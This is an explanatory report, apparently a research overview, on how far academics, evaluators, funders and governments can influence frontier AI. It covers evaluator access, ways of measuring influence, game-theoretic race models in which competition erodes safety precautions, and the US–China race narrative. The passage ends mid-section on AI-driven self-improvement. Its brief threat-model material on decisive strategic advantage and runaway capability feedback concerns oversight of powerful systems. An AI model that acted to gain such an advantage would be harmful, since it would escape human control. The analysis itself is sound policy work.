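# How much influence academic researchers have over the direction of frontier AI

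## What influence over frontier AI means and who might have it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, the kind that write text and software, answer questions across many subjects and carry out tasks on a computer. A few firms train them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Universities once had a larger part. Until 2014 they produced more of each year's notable models than companies did, according to Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*; in 2025, by the count in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), industry produced over 90% of them. (A notable model is one that Epoch AI, a research institute, lists for its performance, historical importance or citations, so the count describes a curated list and not everything that anyone trained.)

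Observers disagree about how much people outside AI companies can still change what those companies build, how fast and under what rules. Some of the disagreement is about the facts, and some arises because they use "influence" to mean several different things.

### The actors

Frontier companies hold the money, chips, data and much of the specialised staff. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also make the most direct decisions: what to train, when to stop and whether to release.

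No university can build a frontier system on a par with industry's, according to Klyman and colleagues. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and Meta announced a purchase of 350,000. Universities instead have published research, graduates whom the companies want to hire, and the standing to test and criticise products they did not make.

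Non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, examine models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They depend on the companies that develop those models for access to them.

Funders pay for work that the market might not. Public funders give researchers grants and sometimes access to government-funded computing capacity, known as public compute. Philanthropic funders support academics and evaluators directly. The categories overlap. For example, the MIT project behind Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* lists Microsoft, IBM, the foundation Good Ventures and the US National Science Foundation among its supporters.

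Governments fund research too, and some run their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They are also the only outsiders that can compel AI developers to act.

### How a frontier model comes about

Bengio and colleagues divide a model's development into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. The stages overlap in practice, and each gives outsiders a different opportunity to influence the model.

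Developers and contract workers first collect and clean the training data, removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful material. This takes a lot of human labour, so wages, online platforms' policies and rules on cross-border contracting all affect it. Legislators can also change what the data contains by restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect) whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. An outsider can change this stage by publishing a better training method, and a government can also change it by altering who can get chips and data.

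In post-training, the developer refines the base model for use. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Academics can contribute techniques, as well as benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models). They can also do some of this work cheaply. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. But this method depends on a stronger model already existing, so it is better suited to spreading existing abilities than to advancing the frontier.

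Developers test their models as they build them, and some invite outsiders to test before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators typically get limited access, limited technical information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access remains at the developer's discretion and often amounts to sending inputs and reading outputs. It also lists practical problems: tight caps on the number of queries, software faults that surface only after hours of running, and model updates midway through testing that invalidate earlier results.

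In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, which could widen access considerably. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that there is already tension over publishing the findings. They say the companies still largely control what evaluators assess, who pays them and what the public learns. An evaluator who finds a serious fault may therefore be able to tell only the company.

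At release, the company combines the model with filters, tools and an interface. It may keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights so that others can run and modify it. Publishing the weights is irreversible. Release is also the stage at which a government could most plainly block a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators should eventually decide, based on independent tests, whether a potentially high-risk model may be released. US state laws so far require less. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois statute that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and a California statute, passed in September 2026, that creates an official designation for verification bodies without requiring developers to use them.

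After release, companies revise their systems in response to feedback and faults. Outsiders need less permission at this stage because the product is in public use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed gender and racial bias in commercial facial-recognition systems. Brookings offers their work as a model for outside audits.

### Counterfactual influence

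Political scientists usually define influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what then happens. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) applies that definition to lobbying, where activity is plentiful and every outcome has several possible causes. The same is true of AI, so isolating one actor's part means asking what would have happened without that actor. The difference the actor makes compared with that scenario is called counterfactual influence. If a professor publishes a method that a company would have found a year later anyway, her influence is the year the company gained and whatever followed from it. If the company would never have looked for the method, her influence is much larger. Nobody observes the world in which she did not publish, so any estimate of her influence depends on a judgement about what would have happened in it.

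An actor can also have influence without visibly changing the outcome. Dür describes a group that loses ground but avoids an even worse result by pushing back against its opponents. A researcher who persuades a company not to drop a safety test would likewise leave little trace in the product.

People can also have a large counterfactual effect without getting their way. For example, a scientist may speed up a technology that she would rather see slowed.

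### Pace, direction and conditions

People can influence the pace of AI (how fast it advances), its direction (which technical path it takes) or its conditions (the rules and openness under which companies build it). Public debate tends not to distinguish these. Stirling (2009), in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, complains that politicians treat history as a race to advance technology without saying in which direction, so discussion is reduced to how fast it advances and who leads. He argues that many paths are usually possible and that one can crowd out the rest.

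Economists study the direction of innovation as well as its pace. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) presents a model in which markets can favour the wrong kind of innovation, with suggestive evidence from industrial automation, health care and energy. The mechanism could also apply to frontier AI, though none of the evidence comes from there. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, proposes influencing direction by speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

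An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a university group publishes a method that halves the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) needed for a model of any given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply the arithmetic. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i),

where i is the money spent on training compute and f combines the price of chips with the efficiency of algorithms. With the new method the same spending yields f(2i), because every dollar now does the work of two. Take a university with $1 million to spend, a start-up with $50 million and a frontier company with $500 million. The start-up can now train a model that used to cost $100 million, and the frontier company one that used to cost $1 billion. A given performance has become cheaper for everybody (the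 "access effect"), and a given budget buys more (the "performance effect"). All three gain, their order stays the same, and the frontier company still reaches new abilities first.

So the university has sped up development without changing its direction, since the company trains the same sort of model for the same purposes and no rule has changed. The speedup may also be smaller than a halving of compute suggests. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If training methods for frontier models improve at a similar rate, one halving brings progress forward by some months, or less if the company was already close to the same idea.

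A method that halved the cost only of models whose reasoning people can inspect would make those models cheaper relative to others. It would influence the direction of AI if companies switched to them as a result, which they might well do. A law requiring an independent audit before release would change the conditions for release, but could leave every training method as it was.

The three affect one another. Cheaper training lets more actors develop powerful models, which Pilz and colleagues expect to complicate coordination, so a gain in pace can make rules harder to uphold. Their basic model assumes that everyone gets the improvement, but they think a leading company is likely to keep its own advances secret and raise its spending, which would increase its advantage.

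### What each kind of evidence can show

Authorship counts show who did a piece of work and who employed them, but not whose wishes the work followed. Joint work can't be credited to universities or companies alone. The 2018 facial-recognition audit, for example, had one author at a university and one at a company. The counts also leave out work that companies don't publish.

Citations have a different defect, which is that they often don't reflect influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) concludes from citations that a few companies increasingly affect modern AI research. Yet it also reports that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with them has grown, so industry's influence would appear to be shrinking by paper count and growing by citation count. *How status of research papers affects the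 way they are read* (2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their citations. In 54% of cases, the cited work had little or no influence on them. Citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence, so raw counts overstate the influence of ordinary papers and understate that of famous ones. Citations also show credit among people who write papers rather than control, and product teams don't need to cite anyone.

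Adoption in a product is more direct evidence of influence, because the company has built a published method into its model. But the company might have developed the same method without the published research. Secrecy also makes adoption hard to establish. Stanford HAI notes that the developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration.

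For changed legal text, political science has more practice. Dür compares three methods:

- Process-tracing follows the steps from a demand to a decision. It tends to underestimate influence, because much lobbying happens behind closed doors.
- Surveys ask who has influence and collect perceptions. On European trade policy, campaign groups complain about the power of business, and business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups.
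- Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each party wanted. It tends to overestimate, since a group may simply like a result that others brought about.

Research on influence has recently converged on measuring preference attainment, or how closely outcomes match what an actor wanted, according to *Studying preference attainment using spatial models*, although tens of definitions of influence remain in use. Dür prefers to combine methods. An AI statute that matches a professor's advice is weak evidence of the professor's influence by itself, because the companies may have wanted the same wording. A new law also doesn't always change what developers do. For example, a developer can comply with California's law on verification bodies by doing nothing.

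Money is the easiest thing to count, but it is only an input to influence. Dür summarises a large American project on 98 policy issues, which found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success. That result probably does not carry over to AI training, where money buys the chips that improve performance. Spending is therefore a better guide to who can set the pace of AI development than to who can write the rules.

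### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. One is whether AI development is a race, meaning a contest that rewards whoever arrives first and punishes whoever slows down. If it is, a company will adopt outside ideas that make it faster and reject those that slow it down, whatever its managers would prefer. If it is not a race, or only partly one, managers have room to choose and outsiders can try to influence their choices.

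Influence can also mean supplying the ideas behind frontier AI. Klyman and colleagues credit academics with nearly all of AI's core technologies, but Brookings notes that the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, came from researchers at Google. Knowing who had an idea first would only partly settle who has influence, because having it first doesn't give anyone control over its use.

People also disagree about who sets the norms for which problems count as important, what makes a good result and what a researcher should publish. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies in which companies appear to draw research towards a limited number of themes. On that reading, influence runs mainly from companies to universities, and an academic who supplies a method may be answering a question a company chose.

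Experts write reports and evaluators submit findings, but a company or a minister may ignore them. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. Whether advice is binding may therefore depend on where a company operates, and may change over time.

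## The view that competing companies set the direction

On this view, outsiders have little influence for two reasons. Companies own almost everything a frontier model needs, so they make the decisions. They also compete, so each has to make much the same decisions as its rivals.

OpenAI warned in its Charter that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this warning and adds that competition could push companies into a race to the bottom even if no one intends it.

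### Companies own the inputs

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how companies reached this position by comparing their computing power, data, skilled people and research output with those of universities. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, counting the ten largest each year and averaging over three years. Across 20 benchmarks, companies held the best score, alone or with university partners, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. Company involvement in publishing grew less. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

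They thought spending probably explained the companies' advantage in hiring and computing. By their figures, companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while civilian US government agencies allocated $1.5 billion.

Universities might have responded by specialising in basic research, as they do in medicine. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* reports Thompson's explanation of why this is harder in AI. A university can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to industry, but a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which the company owns. This argument is weaker now that many developers publish their weights, which lets academics build on models they don't own. It still applies to models that companies keep on their own servers.

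The 96% figure also depends on the number of parameters (a model's adjustable weights), a measure that has become less reliable. Ahmed and his colleagues used it to judge a model's size, as a stand-in for computing power and ability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

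Counting notable models avoids that problem, and companies dominate that count too. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025. Of these, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other bodies and one from academia alone. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Since 2014 Google has produced 191, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities, have produced 26 each.

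Spending has grown a great deal since Ahmed and his colleagues wrote. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion for the year after the results for the third quarter of 2026, up from a little over $640 billion in January. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes that as nearly three times the level two years earlier. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

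These sums are only a rough guide to spending on frontier models. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, and some of it is unrelated to AI. The total also leaves out Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) notes. But no plausible correction would bring the total near what a university could spend.

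### How a race could take the decision away

Owning the inputs lets companies set the direction of frontier AI, but showing that competition determines their choices takes a separate argument. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put that argument in a simple mathematical form two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Four things matter:

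- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety (s)** is how many precautions a team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster, if that team wins.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
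- **Information** is what the teams know about their own and each other's capability.

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

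Take two teams that know both capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e from that success. The follower's expected payoff is then s(1 − e). Or it can overtake. Because it starts D behind, it must set its own safety just below s − D, and its expected payoff is then about s − D. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

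s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It therefore chooses

s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

Suppose that D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The follower's payoffs at different levels of the leader's safety are as follows.

| Leader's safety | Follower lets the leader win | Follower overtakes | Follower's better option |
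|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Overtake |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Overtake |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Let the leader win |

If both teams start out careful, the follower gains by cutting precautions, the leader cuts its own in response, and this continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.4. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if the leader had won at full safety, since the leader's payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower's 0.5 instead of 0.2.

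If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the follower gets 0.8 from letting the leader win and at most 0.8 from overtaking, even when the leader takes every precaution. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the best two. With two teams the gap averages μ/3, so average safety should be μ/(3e) as long as μ is below e, which agrees with their formula for average risk. Strictly speaking, D/e is a ceiling on the leader's safety, because a follower that took more risk than it needed to would force the leader to be even less safe.

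### What one company can do alone

More recent papers argue more strongly that competition forces rivals' choices. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models rival economies that each value their own capability minus some multiple of their opponent's. Anyone who pauses alone loses ground immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future, so both sides cut safety work to the minimum they can get away with. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of a rival reaching AGI first outweighs the value of waiting, even though the standard economic advice is to delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very damaging.

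Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing they may use for research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

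Gan's figures are illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose the speed he had assumed. Impatience and disregard for rivals' losses account for less than a tenth of the companies' willingness to hurry, and he attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. He therefore calculated how strong that contest would have to be to produce such a race, without measuring how strong it is.

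The result about a company holding back alone seems more robust to me than the numbers, because it depends only on companies gaining from being ahead and sharing the danger.

 Gan does caution that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works.

### Beliefs about the lead and the rival

Even in the race model, outsiders have some influence, because teams act on the lead they believe exists. With enmity still at 0.5 and the technology unchanged, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if both teams think the lead is 0.1 rather than 0.2. If they think it is 0.5, the leader takes every precaution. An outsider who publishes a benchmark showing that two companies are nearly level may therefore make both less careful, even if the benchmark is wrong.

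Enmity depends on beliefs too. A company that expects its rival to use AI responsibly and to leave it some of the market has less to fear from losing. In the worked case, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 removed the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, which academics and funders could do.

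Mergers reduce the risk of disaster in the model because the gap between the top two teams is usually smaller when there are more teams. If all teams know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice", which models teams competing to build AI first, is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In one case, there are two teams, each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and capability matters as much as cutting safety (μ = 1). The chance of disaster is then 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67% if both teams know their own and each other's. Teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

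Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use information to react when a rival abandons restraint, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once and can use information only to judge how close the race is. Frontier companies make such decisions repeatedly, which is a reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's model on this point and to think that independent measurement of companies' unreleased systems could help sustain restraint.

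### Where the view is weakest

The fact that companies own the inputs doesn't show that competition forces every choice they make, since a monopolist would own all the inputs and have no competitors. Companies that face the same competition also choose differently. Stanford HAI found that developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets customers use a model without getting its weights. The next most common choice was to publish the weights without restrictions. A defender of the view could reply that a company that is behind has to give its model away to win users, which may be true of some companies. But if every choice a company makes counts as forced, no evidence could count against the view.

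The spending figures are similarly ambiguous, because they fit both a race between companies and an ordinary business with plenty of customers. Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

Companies have to respond to investors as well as rivals, and investors could slow the pace of AI even if no company decided to leave the race. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle put $556.9 billion into capital spending, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated, according to a Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). They need investors to stay patient, but that patience may be running out. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in a November survey by Bank of America,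 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

The race model also assumes a single prize, which goes to the first team to finish and ends the contest. Today several companies sell competing AI models at once, and a company that comes second this year can lead the next. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) changes this assumption by letting the winner's advantage vary and making the outcome uncertain. It argues that countries could then accept a moratorium out of self-interest. How large the advantage would really be is a question of fact that can't be settled with the model.

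The basic model also leaves out agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues say teams could use them to escape the equilibrium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model with an agreement to share the winnings. Suppose the winner has to give the loser a tenth of its prize, with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5 as before. Overtaking is then worth 0.9(s − 0.2) to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6s. The two are equal at s = 0.6, so the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. However, somebody would have to enforce the agreement, and the loser would have to trust the winner to pay.

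Firms may hold back even without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game, where players commit to being always safe or always unsafe. With the payoffs used in that game, only unsafe play is stable if the risk of losing everything is below about 52%, and only safe play is stable if it is above about 92%.

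Those thresholds come from one invented game, but they suggest that self-interested companies may hold back only when they believe the danger is very great. Researchers who changed a company's estimate of the danger could therefore change what it does, even if it cared only about profit. Real companies may not behave like the firms in these models.

The race model is weakest at explaining the direction of AI. It assumes a single goal and a single trade-off, between speed and safety, so it can explain why companies hurry but not why they are all building large general-purpose models. To explain that, its defenders have to add that every company sees the same route as the fastest. That may be true, but if companies learned of that route from published research, the people who published it helped to set the direction.

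## Whether frontier development is a race

The race models show what rivals would do if a prize went to whoever finished first. Whether anyone faces such a prize is a question of fact, and the answer depends on what "race" means. People use the word for at least three claims:

- Companies compete for customers and staff.
- The United States and China compete for leadership in AI.
- Someone will reach a finish line, meaning a level of AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly).

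According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the race metaphor is unsatisfactory because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Car makers, by contrast, have competed for customers for over a century without expecting the competition to end, and countries can compete for leadership in an industry for decades while the lead passes back and forth. Only a finish line would make second place permanent, and so give a company a strong reason to refuse a professor's safety test that would delay it by a month.

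People often treat evidence that companies and countries are competing over AI as evidence that one of them could win permanently. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) when talk of such a race was spreading. They thought the talk reflected real changes, since companies' research groups were competing for a limited supply of talented people and countries such as China were announcing ambitions to lead. Those changes support the claims about business and national leadership, but they don't show that anybody could win permanently. A Hoover Institution paper (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. Both races could exist even if nobody could win them permanently.

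Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar distinction within American policy. In their account, the dominant view in US politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. They argue that it could do so without racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### How the idea of a race with China spread

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article that compared the contest to the space race. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017 and describes how technology companies used those fears.

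Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training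 data.

Politicians of both parties adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from a May 2025 Senate hearing, where Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win against China. Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, had already listed the idea of an AI race among the dominant assumptions behind AI policy.

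Transformer has interests of its own here. Its main funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer's editor co-wrote the academic paper that much of the article relies on. It isn't obvious which way the funding would bias the article. Coefficient Giving works on catastrophic risks, and many people who worry about those risks want the rules that companies have used the race argument to oppose. But Coefficient Giving also paid for work that the article criticises, at two of the think tanks that, by the article's account, seem to have helped persuade the Biden administration that the United States had to reach AGI before China.

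The supposed prize also changed over time. Key members of the Biden administration came to believe that whoever reached AGI first might gain lasting dominance, and tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Trump's officials still spoke of a race, but several rejected the idea that AGI was near. His AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called it "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than China's, which makes the race a contest for market share. These different goals are why Anthropic could use the race to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China while Nvidia, which makes the chips, used it to argue against them.

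The race may still be real. A company can profit from a true claim, and Transformer accepts that some of those who promote this one sincerely believe it. But given the lobbying record, an American executive's statement about China's intentions is poor evidence of them, and Chinese plans and spending are better evidence.

### What China is trying to do

Ó hÉigeartaigh now takes a harder line than he and Cave did in 2018. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and agree that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that neither country has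 imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, whose full title adds that US companies are, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer version of the argument, in which companies, most of them American, are racing one another and justify their haste by pointing to China.

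The Chinese government's published plans support much of this. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI applications across industries, above all to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but not to build it by a certain date or by a particular method. The Chinese term is also broader than the English one and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

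Transformer looked at China's spending, which is harder to disguise than its intentions, and found no concerted government move to pool the country's computing power. A state project to build AGI on the American model would need that. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that adding computing power to language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, China and the United States are working toward different goals.

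Still, there are good reasons to think the race is at least partly real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. That shows Zhipu is poorly funded by American standards, but the comparison leaves out Alibaba, a far larger company that nearly matched Google in Stanford HAI's count of notable models.

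The Chinese government has also shown interest in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution, and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Rendall and his colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". If the government had decided to race in secret, it would not say so in a five-year plan.

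The sceptical papers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, wrote the 2026 chapter and co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article. "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" shares two of its three authors with the earlier *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also denies that a race to AGI is under way, though it accepts that some people think one has started. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reaches a similar view of the contest with China, so the position isn't confined to one group of researchers. But much of the detailed evidence about China comes from a small group of people who cite one another.

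On balance, China wants to lead in AI and to depend less on American technology. There is little public evidence that its government is trying to reach AGI first, and somewhat more evidence that its companies would like to.

### How close the two countries are

Two sides can be in a race even if one didn't mean to enter it, as long as both are near the front. Chinese models come close to American ones on several comparisons. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and best Chinese models at 2.7%, a prominent figure that is easy to misread.

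The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale like chess's Elo system. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

On an Elo-type scale, however, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. The chance that a voter prefers the leader is

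P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in points. With d = 39, P is about 0.56, so the leader is preferred about 56 times in 100, against 50 for two equal models. The percentage depends on where the scale happens to start. If Arena took 1,000 points off every rating, the gap would become 8.4%, and voters would still prefer the leader 56% of the time.

The American model was slightly more popular, but popularity is an imperfect guide to the abilities that would matter in a contest for dominance, because people who choose the answer they prefer aren't testing whether a model can run a research project or break into a network.

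Other comparisons give different sizes for the gap. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were all within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. By September 2026 the gap looked larger on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models it listed. Closed Chinese models may score higher.

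The lead among American companies changes hands often. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the same index with 53 points, and Opus 5.5 passed both later that month. Asia Society also finds that the top model in usage data from Cursor, a program for writing software, changed almost every month in 2025.

These changes of leader are strong evidence that companies compete hard. They also suggest that the race has had no finish line so far, because a leader can quickly lose its advantage. Asia Society concludes that when good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage moves from whoever builds the best one to whoever makes the best use of AI across its economy. That shift would fit well with China's published plans.

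### Whether a lead could become decisive

The best reply is that today's leads are brief only because AI doesn't yet do much to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, explain that AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then help more with the next generation. Better chips and greater investment add to the effect. If this feedback became strong enough, a small lead could grow by itself.

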